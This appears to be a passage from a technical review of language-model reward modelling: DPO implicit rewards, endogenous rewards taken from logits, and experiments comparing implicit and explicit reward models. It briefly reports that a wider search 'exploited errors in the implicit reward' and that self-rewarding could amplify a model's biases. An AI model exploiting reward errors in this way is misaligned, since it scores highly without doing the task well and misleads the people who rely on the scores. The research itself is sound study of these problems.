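The softmax rule gives α log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting for Q gives

α log [π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The left side is the implicit reward, and Rafailov and colleagues show that it equals the true reward shaped with V as the potential. The implicit reward depends only on probabilities, so the logits' offset does not affect it. Summed over a whole response, it equals the total true reward minus V(s₁). V(s₁) cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so DPO can fit the preferences without finding V. Recovering r from the implicit reward would require V for every partial response, which comparisons of whole responses do not provide.

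In text, this ambiguity covers every way of dividing a response's reward among its tokens. A partial response can arise in only one way, by adding its tokens in order. So if two reward functions give every complete response the same total, their accumulated difference at any point depends only on the text so far, and this difference is the potential. For example, a reward given at the word that settles the answer is a shaped version of the same reward given at the end.

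The implicit reward is a sensible choice among these. If the true reward comes only at the end, an earlier token's implicit reward is V(s′) − V(s), the change in the response's value after adding that token. This is a reasonable measure of credit if the model is optimal for the reward. Rafailov and colleagues inserted a wrong salary and a wrong job level into a summary of a post about a job interview. The token rewards of a DPO-trained model picked out both errors and changed little elsewhere. They describe this evidence as qualitative and call for larger studies.

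The absolute level of the implicit reward means little, because its average over the reference model's own choices can never be positive. If the reference model picks each of two tokens half the time and the trained model picks them 73% and 27% of the time, the rewards at α = 1 average −0.12. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why the probabilities of preferred responses often fall during DPO. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on those same responses first, so the average log-probability of the responses has to fall.

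Searching for high-probability responses under a DPO-trained model amounts, in theory, to searching for high reward. In a test on 256 Reddit posts, keeping five candidate summaries at each step raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the human-preferred one by 10 to 15%. Keeping more candidates made the summaries much longer and lowered the rate, which suggests that the search had begun to exploit errors in the implicit reward.

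### Ranking responses with the endogenous reward

Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward of the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RM-Bench, where a reward model must pick the better of two responses. In the Hard pairs, the worse response has the more elaborate style. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The "Yes/No judge" reward is the probability that the same Qwen model answers "Yes" when asked whether a response is good.

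| Reward | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 86.9 | 74.4 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Yes/No judge | 70.7 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Skywork, trained on preferences | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B, trained on preferences | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |

The endogenous reward matches trained reward models without any reward-model training, which is a good result. But it does no better than chance on the Hard pairs, where the Yes/No judge does noticeably better. We would expect this if likelihood follows style as well as quality, though Skywork has the same weakness. The endogenous reward was right 56.7% of the time in mathematics and 53.2% in code.

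Li and colleagues treat the Yes/No judge as a special case of their method, since its reward is also a log-probability. But the judge depends on the model's ability to recognize a good response, while the endogenous reward of the response itself depends on how likely the model is to write it. Qwen's developers had already trained the chat model on preferences, so its logits reflect more than next-token prediction.

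An advantage of the method is that a written instruction can change the reward. When instructed to answer as an academic, the model chose the preferred response in 76.9% of academic pairs. With an entertainment instruction, it did so in only 30.4% of academic pairs but 72.1% of entertainment pairs. A conventional reward model applies the standard in its training data unless someone trains it to follow such instructions.

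### Training on a model's own probabilities

The log-likelihood identity also predicts what happens when a model trains on its own endogenous reward. Suppose we use the plain sum and a penalty of strength c for departing from the original model. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to

π(response | prompt)^(1 + 1/c).

Li and colleagues set c to 0.01, which makes the exponent 101. A response that was 10% more likely than another becomes about 15,000 times as likely. Training on the plain sum would therefore concentrate the model on its most probable responses. This improves the model's output when the most probable response is better than a typical sample, but worsens it when that response is a common mistake.

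Li and colleagues make a more general argument for improvement by proving upper bounds on how far a model's return can fall below the expert's. The bound grows with H²ε for the base model, but only with Hε after training on the endogenous reward. Because these are upper bounds, they don't guarantee that a particular model improves. The difference between them also depends on leaving entropy out of the return, although the theorem assumes the expert values it. At temperature 1, the base model's shortfall in reward plus entropy equals the average, over its own responses, of its log-likelihood minus the expert's. This average is at most Hε, so imitation already has a bound linear in H when entropy is included.

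In their experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on mathematics problems using its own endogenous reward, which was held fixed. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The largest gain was on Minerva, from 12.1 to 22.8, and the smallest was on the AIME 2024 competition, from 19.0 to 20.4. In one example, the original model switched to writing Python code and made up its output, while the trained model gave a short, clear solution.

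The gains are real, but they are weak evidence that the reward measures mathematical correctness. This experiment used the 0.95 weights, which put half of the total weight on roughly the first 14 tokens. An answer that appears 300 tokens into a solution has a weight of about 0.0000002. The reward could favour solutions with familiar openings, but it could hardly depend on whether their final answers are correct. The experiment compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so we can't tell how much of the gain would also come from sampling at a lower temperature or from training on an uninformative reward.

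Li and colleagues warn that a model could amplify its own biases by rewarding them, and suggest adding occasional feedback from people or from rules. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, build a method around the same worry, which they call mimetic bias. For each problem they sample 64 solutions, keep those that pass a check on the final answer, and combine the model's logits on these into a consensus distribution. They then add a shaping bonus to the endogenous reward. Its potential is V(s) minus β times the divergence D(s) between the current policy and the consensus. V cancels, leaving

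α log π(a|s) + β[D(s) − γD(s′)],

so the logits' offset no longer matters.

The base Qwen2.5-72B model scored 46.2% on the MATH benchmark. Training on the plain endogenous reward raised the score to 53.9%, and LC-ERD raised it to 65.2%, or 58.4% without the potential. The shaping theorem implies that a fixed potential can't correct a preference for likely mistakes, because it doesn't change the best policy. The potential must help either by making learning easier or because D changes with the policy. LC-ERD also has a separate loss that pulls the model's logits towards those of the consensus. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the answer check, which gives the model information that its own probabilities don't contain.

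### Why implicit reward models generalize worse

Several groups had found that implicit rewards rank new responses less accurately than explicit reward models, which compute a score with a separate output layer. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same preferences with the same loss, so that only the reward formula differed.

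One suspected cause was that an implicit reward model must learn to write good responses to recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, yet it never produced a valid route itself. This is possible because the implicit reward depends on a ratio of probabilities. If a response's probability rises from one in a trillion to 2.7 in a trillion, its reward increases by α, but the model is still almost certain never to write it.

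Razin and colleagues' own explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on the exact tokens. Suppose each response is a single token and training changes only the output weights. Training on a preference for "yes" over "no" then changes only the weights for those two tokens, so the model learns nothing about "sure" and "never". They prove that its accuracy on such unseen tokens stays at 50%. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of the response, which is often similar for "yes" and "sure", so what it learns about one can carry over to the other.

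With longer responses, implicit reward models can do worse than if they had learned nothing. Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement, using four agreeing and four disagreeing responses, then tested them on paraphrases of those responses. The explicit models were right every time and the implicit ones about 2% of the time. Raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of other wordings with the same meaning.

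The next experiments used larger datasets and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy, where 0.5 is chance. "Reworded" responses are similar in meaning to the training data but worded differently, and they include translations. "New subject" means that the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics and code.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
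|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | same kind of data | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| General chat | reworded | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| General chat | new subject | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | same kind of data | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Mathematics | reworded | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | new subject | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Implicit models did better than explicit ones when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. They also found that, where implicit models did worse, removing the reference model from the implicit reward did not close the gap. This finding is relevant to the endogenous reward, which has no reference model. However, the endogenous reward involves no preference training, and their experiments did not test it.

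The difference is similar for agents that take many steps. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters attempt nine kinds of task, such as shopping on a website and playing text games, and used a reward model to choose the best of five attempts. The average score was 61.5 with an explicit reward model, 54.7 with an implicit one, and 52.7 for a single attempt without either. This comparison is less controlled than Razin and colleagues', because the explicit model learned from step-by-step values estimated by tree search, while the implicit one learned only from final outcomes. The two reward models tied at 94.8 on a household task that both had trained on, with a policy fine-tuned for that task.

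*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a 2025 method, the Q-function Reward Model, that gets around this problem by separating scoring from writing instead of using the same probabilities for both. A separate scorer can raise the score of one good wording without lowering another's, but it must be trained, and reading rewards from existing logits was meant to avoid that extra training.
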